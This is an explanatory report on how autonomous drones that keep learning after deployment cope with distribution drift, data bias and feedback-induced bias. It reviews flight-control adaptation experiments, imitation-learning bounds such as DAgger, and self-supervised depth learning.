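# Data bias and distribution drift in autonomous drones that keep learning outdoors

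## How does a drone keep learning after it is deployed?

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies part or all of its mission without a pilot steering it. Many rely on machine learning, in which engineers train software with examples instead of writing out every rule. Usually this training ends before the drone's first working flight. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee et al., 2025) reports that models across the field ordinarily keep the same parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, after deployment until somebody trains a new version. Some drones, mostly in research, instead update their models with data from their own flights.

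Continual learning means repeatedly updating a trained model with new data instead of retraining it from scratch. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) describes two conflicting demands on it. The model must adapt as the distribution of its data changes, and it must avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Outdoors, the distribution changes with the light, season, wind and terrain, a problem engineers call distribution drift. The drone also records only the places, hours and weather in which it flies, which leads to data bias.

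### What a drone can learn

A perception model turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into objects or distances that the rest of the software can use, such as a tree twelve metres ahead. Some perception models locate the drone itself. The one in *GeoMFD* (2026) does this by matching the drone's camera view with images of the same places from another viewpoint.

A dynamics model predicts motion. Given the drone's position, orientation and speed, and a command to the rotors, it estimates where the aircraft will be a moment later. Textbook physics supplies most of the answer and learning supplies a correction. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, write the prediction for a four-rotor drone as a sum:

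next state = physics(state, command) + correction(state, command, z)

Here z is a short list of numbers that a neural network estimates from recent flight data. It represents effects that the physics model omits and no sensor measures directly, such as wind or a heavier payload.

A control policy turns observations into commands. In the same system, from a robotics group at the University of Zurich, the policy takes the drone's current observation and z, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates fifty times a second.

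*LiLib* (2026) proposes a model that predicts how much a radio signal weakens between the drone and the ground. The model is small enough to learn on board in a few hundred bytes of memory.

### The learning loop

Whatever the model, the cycle is much the same: fly, record, select, label, update, test, fly again.

A drone needs a model that already works tolerably well for its first flight. Xing and colleagues start with a policy trained in a simplified simulator. This policy only has to keep the drone near its task so that it can collect useful data safely.

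During flight, the drone records images or its own states and commands. A person or a rule then selects what to keep. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier system from the same Zurich group, uses a rolling buffer in which new flight data replace old, so data from last week's wind are lost. The 2026 system instead keeps a growing store. With images, the difficulty is the volume of data. The software company Scaleout picks out uncertain detections and unfamiliar objects for a person to label, according to its chief executive in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*.

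A label is the answer that the model should have given. Training software uses labels to change the parameters in small steps so that the model's answers move closer to the labels. To limit forgetting, many methods mix stored older examples into the new data, a technique called replay.

Control policies usually have to be updated indirectly, because no one can label the ideal command for every instant of a flight. Xing and colleagues therefore first update the dynamics model using the recorded flights, then train the policy in a simulator built on that model. For each simulated run, the software draws a random z and keeps it fixed throughout, so the policy trains under a range of conditions, not only the most recent one. The simulator is differentiable, which means the software can calculate how a small change in each policy parameter would alter the outcome of a run and adjust the parameters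 accordingly.

The right test for a drone's model depends on whether the model will keep learning in flight. Lesort and colleagues distinguish two measures. Current performance is the expected error of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, summed over all the conditions it has met. It suits a model that someone will check and then deploy frozen. Cumulative performance is the sum of the errors made during learning, with each new batch of data scored using the version of the model that existed before it learned from that batch. With ℓ for the error and θ for the parameters, current performance is Σ ℓ(θ_T) over conditions 1 to T, and cumulative performance is Σ ℓ(θ_{t−1}). A drone that learns in the air needs the cumulative measure because it makes the intermediate errors while flying, even if its final version is good.

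The drone then flies again, and the cycle repeats. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues repeated the cycle while a real drone flew a figure of eight in intermittent wind, and its average distance from the intended path fell from about 41 cm to about 9 cm. They controlled the wind, and the drone got its position from motion-capture cameras around the flight area, so the result shows that the cycle works under laboratory conditions.

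### Where the labels come from

Labels from people are the most flexible but the slowest to get. A person can draw a box around a vehicle that the model missed. In a March 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, Ukraine's defence minister spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

For some quantities, a trusted second sensor can provide the labels instead of a person. For example, a laser rangefinder that points the same way as the camera can provide the distances for training a model that estimates distance from images alone. There are no labels beyond the laser's range, and any errors in the laser's measurements end up in the labels.

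The labels that take the least effort to get come from the model itself. Software treats the model's own answer as correct and trains the model on it, perhaps only when the model is confident. Such an answer is called a pseudo-label, and training on a wrong one reinforces the mistake. Pseudo-labels are one tool of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use with unlabelled incoming data. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) distinguish test-time adaptation, which aims at immediate robustness on a single task, from continual learning, which revises what the model stores for the long term.

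Flight control has a source of its own, measured motion. Pan and colleagues compute each label by subtraction:

residual acceleration = measured acceleration − acceleration predicted by physics

If the physics model predicts no sideways acceleration and the drone measures 0.5 m/s² to the left, the label is 0.5 m/s² to the left, and the dynamics model learns to expect it in that state. The label arrives almost immediately and without human involvement, which largely explains why learning within seconds is much more common in flight control than in vision. However, the label is only as accurate as the measurement. Pan and colleagues also used motion capture in their real flights, but a drone outdoors has to rely on satellite positioning, inertial sensors and cameras, whose errors become errors in the labels.

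### Where the update happens

A drone's model can be updated during flight. Pan and colleagues run three processes at once: one flies the drone with the latest policy, one refits the dynamics model to the newest data, and one retrains the policy in simulation. In their trajectory tests, the policy compensated for a large mismatch between simulator and aircraft within two updates, or ten seconds of flight. Xing and colleagues ran both the policy and the learning on computers off the drone. In this report, "onboard learning" means updating the model during flight, whether the learning runs on the drone or on computers connected to it by a live link.

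A drone can adjust in flight without learning. When a familiar wind returned, the 2026 Zurich system changed only its estimate of z, not the policy's parameters, and recovered in roughly one second. The method of Pan and colleagues had to refit its dynamics model to the wind, and took about five seconds.

Alternatively, the drone can land before its model is retrained. *Using Machine Learning to Take Stay-or-Go Decisions in Data-driven Drone Missions* (2025) describes a drone that decides at each point of interest whether staying or moving on is likely to save mission time. Retraining may run while the batteries charge, and the drone loads the new model before its next mission, so heavy computation takes up no flight time. This becomes a gated update only if engineers also test and approve the new model before the drone loads it; training on a ground computer is not enough.

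A manufacturer can do the same centrally, with data from many drones and far more computing power, but it then has to send the new version to the drones. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) shrink the update file for swarms of mixed drones while trying to lose as little accuracy as possible.

Designers must also choose whether a drone updates one model or keeps several. *GeoMFD* updates a single model as the drone moves between environments, because separate models take up storage and require a way to choose between them. The storage argument is conceptual and not based on measured hardware use. *LiLib* keeps a library of very small models, because one model fitted to all past data would average radio conditions that have little in common, such as those in suburbs and high-rise districts. The better approach probably depends on model size, since a model of a few hundred bytes is easier to duplicate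 than a vision network.

### Shift, in symbols

Let x stand for what the drone's sensors deliver and y for the correct answer, such as "bird" or "safe to land". A distribution states how probable each value is. So p(x) describes which images turn up and how often, p(y) how common each correct answer is, and p(y|x) how probable each answer is once the image is known. The joint distribution p(x, y) covers images and answers together, and one can split it in two ways:

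p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies shifts by what changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. At dusk, for example, images become darker and lose contrast, but the correct label for an image of a power line stays the same. A model trained only on daytime images may still fail to recognize the power line.

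In a label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. For example, a drone that sorts small flying objects into birds and other drones will see a much larger share of birds in the migration season, though each bird looks as it did before. Suppose a distant dark speck is equally typical of both classes. The probability that it is a bird is 50% when birds and drones are equally common and 90% when nine objects in ten are birds, but a model trained before the migration, when the two were equally common, will still estimate 50%.

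In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, a drone that chooses its own landing sites should treat a newly frozen lake as unsafe. Some weeks later the ice is thick enough to land on, but it may look the same from above. If it does, the drone cannot detect the change from unlabelled images and needs other information, such as a measurement of the ice.

Real weather usually changes several factors at once, and researchers also use the terms for drift differently. Lesort and colleagues call covariate shift "virtual drift" and reserve "real concept drift" for changes in p(y|x). Ashrafee and colleagues use "concept drift" for a known class that reappears looking different. They include lighting and season among the causes, so dusk would qualify. Readers who see "concept drift" in a paper therefore have to check which quantity is changing.

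### Drift in the world, drift in the model, and bias

Distribution drift is distribution shift that develops over time during deployment. It comes from changes in the surroundings or the drone's hardware rather than in the model. Hodge and colleagues list rain, fog, blurred cameras and worn sensor mounts as causes. Model drift is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its own updates. An engineer can tell the two apart by keeping either the model or the data fixed. If two versions of a model give different answers to the same stored images, the model has changed. If one unchanged version makes more errors in December than in June, the cause is in the incoming data.

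Data bias is a systematic difference between the data collected and the conditions in which the drone must work. It can exist without any change over time. An operator who flies only on calm mornings has a biased record from the first week, even if the climate and the model never change. Hodge and colleagues name biased sampling as a cause of shift and point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, which applies to flying a drone in a gale. When the drone's own actions determine what data it collects next, the result is feedback-induced data bias.

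Distribution drift can lead to data bias, which can lead to model drift. For example, autumn brings fog to a valley (distribution drift). The drone stays on the ground in fog, so its recordings contain none (data bias). An update on those recordings then changes how the model handles fog (model drift), and nobody will notice the change until the drone flies in fog.

### What is in use

Onboard learning is still mainly a research subject, and drones in service mostly run fixed models or receive updates that have been approved first. Public sources from 2026 support this, with one exception. Xing and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most learning-based controllers are still deployed as if learning were complete. Scaleout's chief executive told TechRadar that small aircraft typically run their models in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground, and that onboard learning "exists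 in research".

The exception is a brochure from his own company, Scaleout. *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) states that a drone that loses its signal in mid-mission "continues learning" and merges its updates with those of the other drones when it reconnects. The merging uses federated learning, which combines model updates from several devices without pooling their raw data. The brochure is sales material and describes no flight in which this happened, and the field trials it mentions concern a product for ground stations. The chief executive's account deserves more weight because he had a commercial reason to claim more than he did.

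Ukraine offers the largest visible case of drone models that keep changing in service, with companies training the models on data that the drones supply. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews and describes the situation around 2024, found that developers were training small models on small datasets so that the models would run on cheap chips and could be retrained quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a small number compared with the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that by June 2026 more than 100 companies were training models on a shared government store of field data, which includes recordings from different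 weather, times of day and sensors.

The delivery company Zipline has described how it dealt with an oscillation that made an aircraft unstable. Its engineers reproduced the fault in simulation, fixed it there, checked that the fix did not harm overall performance, and added the case to the automatic tests for later versions. This was ordinary flight software rather than a learned model, but a gated update would follow the same procedure. Armed forces and companies do not publish everything they fly, so a drone that learns in the air may already be in service without a public record.

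## Why not train the drone once and leave it unchanged?

If the model is fixed, the drone flies with the same version that engineers tested. The model cannot lose an earlier ability or learn from a wrong label after training ends, and engineers can reproduce a fault from one drone on any other that carries the same file. But the surroundings and the aircraft keep changing. How much that matters depends on how much the changes degrade performance, and on whether broader initial training would have covered them.

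### What changes, and how fast

| Timescale | What changes | Model mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Gusts, turbulence near walls and the ground | Dynamics model, control policy |
| Seconds to minutes | Passing cloud, glare | Perception model |
| Hours | Sun angle, length of shadows, dusk | Perception model |
| Hours | Battery charge, and with it the thrust that a given motor command produces | Dynamics model, control policy |
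| Months | Foliage, crops, snow cover | Perception model, including any that locates the drone by matching images |
| Months to years | Scratched lenses, loose camera mounts | Perception model |
| Months to years | Worn motors, chipped propellers | Dynamics model, control policy |
| At once, on a move to a new area | Terrain, buildings, local wind | All of them |

The table includes the battery and propellers because a dynamics model describes the aircraft as well as the air around it. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware wear, battery depletion and aerodynamic effects as sources of error that a fixed control policy cannot correct.

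A drone can also change what its camera sees within a minute by climbing. *MESSI* (Pinkovich, Matalon and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,525 labelled drone images of two Israeli cities, taken from heights between 10 and 120 metres. In images taken from higher up, buildings and water filled more of the picture, while roads and people filled less. This is a label shift, and it comes with a change in appearance because every object also looks smaller.

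The speed of a change limits which kind of update can help. A gust usually ends before an in-flight learning system finishes one update, which takes about nine seconds in Ren and colleagues' system. Ordinary feedback control, which reacts to each error as it appears, has to handle gusts. Snow cover lasts for weeks or months, long enough for engineers to train, test and approve a new model on the ground. Onboard learning helps most with changes between these extremes, such as a steady wind, an unfamiliar payload or a propeller that chips on take-off.

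### How much accuracy a fixed vision model loses

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how much performance drops on unfamiliar data. It tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on Earth-observation imagery and then tuned for particular tasks. In each test, the model was trained for a task on one dataset and then tested on another that differed in source, date, location or sensor. Over 11 tasks and five types of shift, the models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data. Architecture, model size and tuning method made no consistent difference, and general vision models and models trained from labels alone were about as robust as the geospatial models.

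That 20% comes from a benchmark of Earth-observation imagery, not drone video, so it is not a forecast for a drone's camera. Its cause is also hard to identify. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind usually vary several factors at once, so a change of region may also bring a different sensor and season. The direction of the result does agree with other work, including *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), in which fixed classifiers lost accuracy on aerial photographs from other collections.

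Model size may matter more when the image itself is damaged. *REOBench* (2025) applied twelve kinds of perturbation to high-resolution overhead images and found noticeable losses in performance, but robustness varied with the type and size of the model. Large networks may handle a blurred picture of a familiar place better than a sharp picture of an unfamiliar one.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) isolates the effect of weather by using synthetic images of the same scene with and without it to test how well a detector spots drones. The score is mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or places its bounding boxes badly. Snow lowered the score by 8.2 percentage points when loosely placed boxes counted as correct, and by 12.2 points under stricter scoring. Rain lowered it less, and falling leaves hardly at all. Missed objects increased much more than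 false alarms did. If a drone's own obstacle detector behaves the same way, snow will mostly make it miss obstacles, which is more dangerous in flight than a false alarm.

Snow also affects navigation. A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its movement by tracking distinctive details from one camera image to the next, and smooth snow has few of them. In *One year in a forest* (2026), which used recordings from a ground robot in a subarctic forest, flat snow was the main cause of position drift for all three camera-based methods. One method found fewer than 50 trackable details per image in winter-only recordings, and its drift error exceeded 7%. The effect was weaker on ploughed roads. A drone looking straight down on a snowfield would probably have even less to track, although trees and buildings would help it at greater height.

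Very little of the evidence on bad weather comes from drones that flew in it. For *FlyAwareV2*, Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025) found hardly any drone images in rain or fog, because flying in heavy rain or dense fog is impractical. They used software to add weather to about 2,000 real frames, mostly from clear days, and included 288,000 frames from a simulator. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) also relies on simulated weather. Fixed models clearly lose accuracy outside their training conditions, but how much a real drone would lose in real fog remains poorly known.

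### Training one model for many conditions

People who prefer fixed models usually point to domain randomization. Engineers randomly vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the real world is likely to fall within the range the model has practised on. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (Scaramuzza and Kaufmann, 2023) describes this method for a racing drone that has to find the next gate. The simulator varied the lighting, gate shape, floor texture and background, and the images did not need to look realistic. Because of this variation, the network could not rely on any particular floor or light to recognise a gate. It transferred to a real drone without any real training images.

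A related technique removes variable details from the input before the policy receives it. For flight through forests, Scaramuzza and Kaufmann's group gave the policy depth images, which record the distance to each point. The drone computed these images from two cameras. A green tree and a snow-covered tree differ in colour but look similar in depth. The policy learned entirely in simulation by imitating an expert program that had information a real drone would not have. With its parameters frozen and all sensing and computing done on board, the policy then flew a real quadrotor through dense forest at 10 m/s. It also flew the drone over snow-covered terrain and among derailed trains and collapsed buildings.

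This is a stronger outdoor demonstration than anything in the adaptation experiments discussed below. It does not show that one model will work all year, because one successful flight over snow does not measure how often the policy fails there. Scaramuzza and Kaufmann count the frozen parameters as a limitation and suggest that drones may need online learning to match professional pilots. Scaramuzza later co-authored both of the Zurich adaptation studies below.

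Some researchers look for robustness in the architecture of the network instead. Chahine and colleagues, writing in *Science Robotics* in 2023, used liquid neural networks, in which each artificial neuron follows a differential equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) · x + f(x, I) · A

Here x is the neuron's state, I its input, τ a basic response time, f a learned function and A a learned constant. Because f is added to 1/τ, the input alters how quickly the neuron responds. The learned parameters stay the same during flight and only x changes. The networks learned from human demonstrations to fly towards a target, and the researchers then tested them in seasons and surroundings absent from the demonstrations. Liquid networks transferred better than the other architectures tested. This is direct evidence that a fixed model can perform a fairly simple skill across seasons. Flying to a visible target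 does not test whether the same network could keep a drone clear of thin branches or hold it in position in a strong wind.

A third possibility is to use a much larger model, in the hope that broad enough training will leave few conditions unfamiliar. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a policy study of military drones, concludes that large general-purpose models have not yet been shown to perform reliably in variable conditions and are too slow for many fast tasks. It estimates that, if present trends hold, models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. *EarthShift* gives further reason for caution, since larger models did not hold up better there, but those were specialised image models, so the result is little evidence of how a general-purpose system would perform.

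### Three flight experiments with adaptation

The case for adaptation comes mainly from research on flight control. Ren and colleagues build on the in-flight updates of Pan and colleagues, from the same Zurich group, to make the drone fly faster. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, Texas A&M University, 2026) directly compares an adaptive controller with one that relies on domain randomization.

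| Study | Aircraft | Disturbance in real flights | Source of position data | What ran on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Quadrotors of 190 g (260 g with an attached stand) and 600 g | Wind from a fan, added weight, mismatch with the simulator | Motion capture | Low-level flight controller only |
| Ren and colleagues | Quadrotor of 192 g | Wind from a fan, 60 g payload, clipped propellers | Motion capture | Low-level flight controller only |
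| Saj and colleagues | Crazyflie quadrotor of 31.5 g | Central, off-centre and swinging payloads, no wind tests | Sensors on the drone | Position estimation and control of rotation rates; the policy ran on a separate computer |

Pan and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method cut hovering error by 81% compared with one controller and 55% compared with another. The second controller, DATT, is a fixed policy trained with random pushes of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. With no push or a push of 0.5 m/s², it hovered about as accurately as their updated policy, and both had errors of roughly 1 cm. With a push of 2 m/s², twice its training limit, DATT's error rose to 23 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for the updated policy.

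Results were more mixed when the simulated drone had to follow a path. Within its training range, DATT followed a circle with errors of 4 to 6 cm, compared with 13 to 17 cm for the updated policy. Under the large push, DATT crashed on both the circle and a figure of eight, while the updated policy kept flying. A wider training range could prevent these crashes, but Pan and colleagues observed that DATT then learned more slowly and ended up with lower scores. The choice between the methods therefore depends largely on how well the designer can predict the range of disturbances before the first flight.

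Ren and colleagues start with a slow, cautious flight and let the drone speed up as its dynamics model improves. A single number, α, stretches or compresses the time allowed for a planned path. The software adjusts it to reduce a cost:

cost(α) = w₁ · α + w₂ · Σ penalty(predicted error(α) − permitted error)

A small α means a fast flight. The penalty is close to zero while the predicted distance from the path stays well below the permitted error, so the first term pushes the speed up. Near that limit, the penalty grows and the drone stops accelerating or slows down. On a straight back-and-forth course, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. In an inspection task with a fan blowing across the route, two minutes of training cut the flight from 12 seconds to 7. When the researchers clipped the propellers or added a payload, the tracking error fell sharply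 after one update, and the drone settled at a lower top speed that suited its condition.

The rise from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s overstates the advantage of learning over a fixed model, because the drone started slowly by design and part of the gain comes from compressing the timetable. A simulation in a 5 m/s wind gives a better idea of what the learned correction contributes. The full system reached 6.8 m/s, while a version with the same speed adjustment but no learned correction got no faster than 4.7 m/s. The method also assumes position data as accurate and prompt as motion capture provides.

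The study by Saj and colleagues has the worst result for domain randomization. Their randomized controller oscillated visibly in calm air, with an average hovering error of 11.1 cm, compared with 7.4 cm for a controller trained without disturbances and 2.4 cm for the adaptive one. The researchers considered the randomized controller unsafe to fly with a payload and did not test it further. With a central payload of 25% of the drone's weight, the error rose to 16 cm for the controller trained without disturbances, but only to 3 cm for the adaptive one.

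Randomization can still work, since DATT also trained with it and hovered very precisely. But Saj and colleagues used random forces of up to 0.1 newtons along each axis, about a third of their tiny drone's weight, while the pushes in DATT's training were about a tenth of the aircraft's weight. A policy trained to withstand violent pushes at any moment may well overreact to sensor noise. The adaptive controller from Saj and colleagues trained under the same random forces, but it also received an estimate of the force acting on it at that moment, so its response did not have to suit every possible force at once.

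The comparison was also not quite even. The adaptive controller had the benefit of a calibration from three short real flights and of a correction that gradually adds thrust for as long as the drone is too low:

thrust correction ← thrust correction + η · (desired height − measured height)

where η is a small constant. This is an old idea from control engineering, and it can compensate for a weakening battery without any machine learning. The other learned controllers did not take this input, so some of their disadvantage under a central payload may come from the missing correction.

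### Inferring the wind or relearning it

Engineers use the word "adaptive" for two mechanisms with very different consequences for safety. One infers the present conditions without changing the policy's parameters, as the system of Xing and colleagues does with z when a familiar wind returns. The other changes the parameters. Saj and colleagues use inference, with a second network that estimates the disturbance from the last 64 observations, including the commands to the individual motors. DATT also infers the conditions, but estimates them differently. Pan and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, change the parameters, so after each update the drone flies with a policy that nobody has tested.

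For approval purposes, a policy that only estimates disturbances is still a fixed model. Engineers can test it beforehand over a range of estimated disturbances, and it returns to its earlier behaviour when the wind drops. The estimate does not have to be very accurate. In the Texas flights with a central payload, the estimated mass was wrong by 3% to 7%, yet the drone held its position within about 3 cm on average.

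The estimator's weakness is that it, too, was trained under particular conditions. Saj and colleagues note that their estimator infers forces from motor commands by assuming that all the motors respond alike, so uneven wear would make its estimates worse. Recalibration on the ground could correct slow wear, and would be a small gated update. Changing the policy in flight is easier to justify when the disturbance lies outside the training range and arrives too suddenly for the drone to land first. The clearest support for this is that DATT crashed in simulation, but neither Zurich study repeats that comparison with real aircraft in outdoor wind.

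A drone can infer less from camera images during flight, because unlabelled winter images do not show which white shape is a parked car. Winter arrives over weeks, so an operator can usually label some images from the first snowy flights, or borrow them from a colder region, and have a tested model ready for the rest of the season.

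## How does a drone's own flying bias the data it learns from?

Images from the first snowy flights show only the places where the drone flew, and the drone's software chose much of that route. Suppose a policy always turns away from trees at ten metres. Its recordings contain many distant trees and hardly any close ones, and the next policy trains on those recordings. If that next policy one day turns too late, the drone will be close to a tree, a view for which the policy has almost no training. This effect of one policy's flight path on the next policy's training data is feedback-induced data bias.

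A drone's steering commands change what its camera sees next, but most machine learning methods assume that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, as is true of software that sorts photographs. A policy can therefore score well on recordings of a skilled pilot and still fail in flight, because its small errors take it to places where the pilot never went.

### How small errors add up

The clearest mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

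cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. A mistake may put it in a state that the expert never visited, so it may then go wrong on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The bound is therefore T × ε × T, or εT². In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

The bound changes if ε is the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits:

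cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When a drone drifts half a metre sideways over an open field, u is small because a pilot can easily steer back. When a drone is flying fast towards a trunk one metre away, u may be close to T, and labelling the copy's own states gives no better guarantee.

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and a flight of T = 100 steps (ten seconds at ten commands a second), the drone could lose the equivalent of at most ten steps under the T²ε bound, or a tenth of a step under the Tε bound, taking u as 1 and ignoring constants. An error rate of 0.001 is also harder to reach in the copy's own states, which include the awkward positions it gets itself into.

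Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to reach the lower bound. The expert flies first, and a policy trains on the recordings. That policy then flies while the expert supplies the correct command for each state it reaches. The new examples join the old ones, another policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee requires an expert who can label every state reached, a type of policy that can copy the expert well across all the collected data, a suitable learning method, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T.

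In a racing game, a controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the human recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

Theorists have since disagreed about how bad plain copying has to be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying recorded demonstrations can also keep the extra cost proportional to T. Their proof uses a different training loss and assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results depend on a precision no learner can reach for continuous actions such as a drone's thrust. They proved that, for smooth, deterministic policies, the error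 can grow exponentially with T, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself.

That proof concerns specially constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues did not see error grow with T in a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and a typical drone may behave more like that robot. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain copying avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough, so the variety of the recordings matters as well as their number.

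### Teaching a drone to recover in a forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger outdoors in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*. A small quadrotor on a light tether flew forward through woodland at a fixed speed, and a learned controller steered it left or right using images from one camera. Because the pilot avoided trees early, most of his demonstrations showed straight flight with trees to the side, and none showed the hard turn a drone needs when it is heading for a nearby trunk.

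In later rounds, the controller flew while the pilot moved a joystick that only recorded his commands. Without feedback from the aircraft, he tended to turn too hard, so the researchers added a line on his screen that showed roughly where his command would take the drone. He could also label the video afterwards at a third of normal speed.

After three rounds in a park with about one tree per 12 by 12 metres, the drone flew around 50 metres between failures, while the pilot had flown over 220 metres without hitting a tree. In dense forest, with one tree per 3 by 3 metres, the drone flew about 40 metres and the pilot about 80. Over 3.4 km of flying, the system avoided more than 680 trees. In the park, collisions with large trees in plain view became rare by the third round, as one would expect from DAgger. However, the outdoor tests did not include a controller trained on an equal amount of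 pilot-only flying, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

DAgger did not help with obstacles that the recordings barely showed. Branches and leaves caused 32% of the failures in the park. They rarely appeared in the training data, and the pilot could hardly see them in the images. Another 29% of the failures involved trees outside the camera's narrow view. A follow-up from the same project, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), acknowledges that the method handles only the minor shift caused by the drone's own errors and does not transfer smoothly to new environments.

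DAgger is also limited by the expert's time. *RAPID* (2025) points out that a planner trained this way needs frequent real-time labels from a strong expert. In a simulator, a program can supply the labels, as it did for the forest policy from Scaramuzza and Kaufmann's group, but outdoors a person has to keep watching and labelling.

### A drone that teaches itself to see distance

A second sensor can replace the human expert. In *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016), van Hecke, de Croon and colleagues used a pair of cameras to teach a drone to judge distance with one, so that it could keep flying if the other failed. Stereo vision measures how far objects shift between the two images, which is larger for closer objects. The software averaged the shift over the image and used that average as the label. The single-camera model learned to estimate it from small patterns of texture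 and brightness. When the average passed a threshold, the drone stopped and turned in a random direction.

This rule biases the data because the drone, under stereo control, turns as soon as it gets too close, so it hardly ever records views from closer than the threshold. The single-camera model needs those views to learn to detect that the drone has turned too late.

The researchers compared three learning strategies in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room. Each began with one minute of stereo flight, then four more minutes of learning and a five-minute test. During the test, the single-camera model steered, and stereo vision took over only when the drone came too close to a wall. The number of overrides measures how many collisions would have been likely without stereo vision.

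| Strategy | What steered during the four minutes | Average overrides in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold turkey" | Stereo vision | 25.1 |
| DAgger | A random mix, with stereo making 25% of the decisions | 10.7 |
| "Training wheels" | The single-camera model, with stereo vision taking over near obstacles | 4.3 |

The differences were statistically significant over 30 experiments. All the strategies produced roughly 40 turns per test, so "training wheels" did not do best merely by turning more often. Van Hecke and colleagues suggest that it worked best because it let the drone go past the usual turning point and learn from what it saw there, while the random mix more often made the drone turn early.

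They then tried "training wheels" on a real drone that did all its learning on board, in a plywood room of about 5 by 5 metres. Over ten flights, stereo vision had to take over an average of more than three times per flight, ranging from zero to seven. The drone avoided most obstacles after four to five minutes of learning, but it explored less of the room than it had with stereo vision. They did not test the other strategies on the real drone, so the comparison between strategies rests on simulation. The walls also had added texture to make stereo vision reliable, and a drone flying over smooth snow outdoors would not have that texture.

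The bias also affected the test results. In the real flights, the single-camera model flagged only 47% of the frames that stereo vision classed as too close. This figure understates how well the model worked, because when it worked well, the drone turned before reaching the stereo threshold. The too-close frames therefore came mainly from moments when the model was late or wrong.

Training a robot on data shaped by its own actions does not always make it perform worse. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) tested robots that anticipate what a user needs, training them on data with and without the effects of their own actions. With those effects included, two methods lost 7.6% and 5.3% on a measure of user actions saved, while a third, built for continual learning, improved. These robots were not drones, but the result suggests that the effect depends on the learning method and that designers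 should measure it before assuming harm.

### Thousands of nearly identical frames

A drone's camera may take 30 pictures a second, each almost the same as the one before. Training software normally shuffles images so that each small change to the model's parameters reflects the whole dataset. If the model learns from video in its original order, each change reflects the current scene, and a minute above one field can shift the model towards fitting that field.

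Safa, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to SLAM on the Fly in Unknown Environments*, studied this problem with recorded drone flights in a warehouse. Their model reconstructs each image from a small set of learned patterns, which the navigation software uses to recognise places it has already visited. The model learns only when its error rises from one frame to the next:

surprise = error on the new frame − error on the previous frame

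If the surprise is zero or negative, the software skips the update. On replay of a recorded flight, the model reconstructed the images better with this rule than without it. Under some settings, learning from every frame made the model unstable.

The effect on navigation was mixed. On the hardest of the three flights, the average position error was 1.60, compared with 4.26 for a standard method with hand-designed image features. The standard method was more accurate on the two easier flights, and a network trained beforehand on the same warehouse was more accurate on all three. The rule could also skip useful frames on a long flight over uniformly unfamiliar forest, where the error it relies on may stay high without rising.

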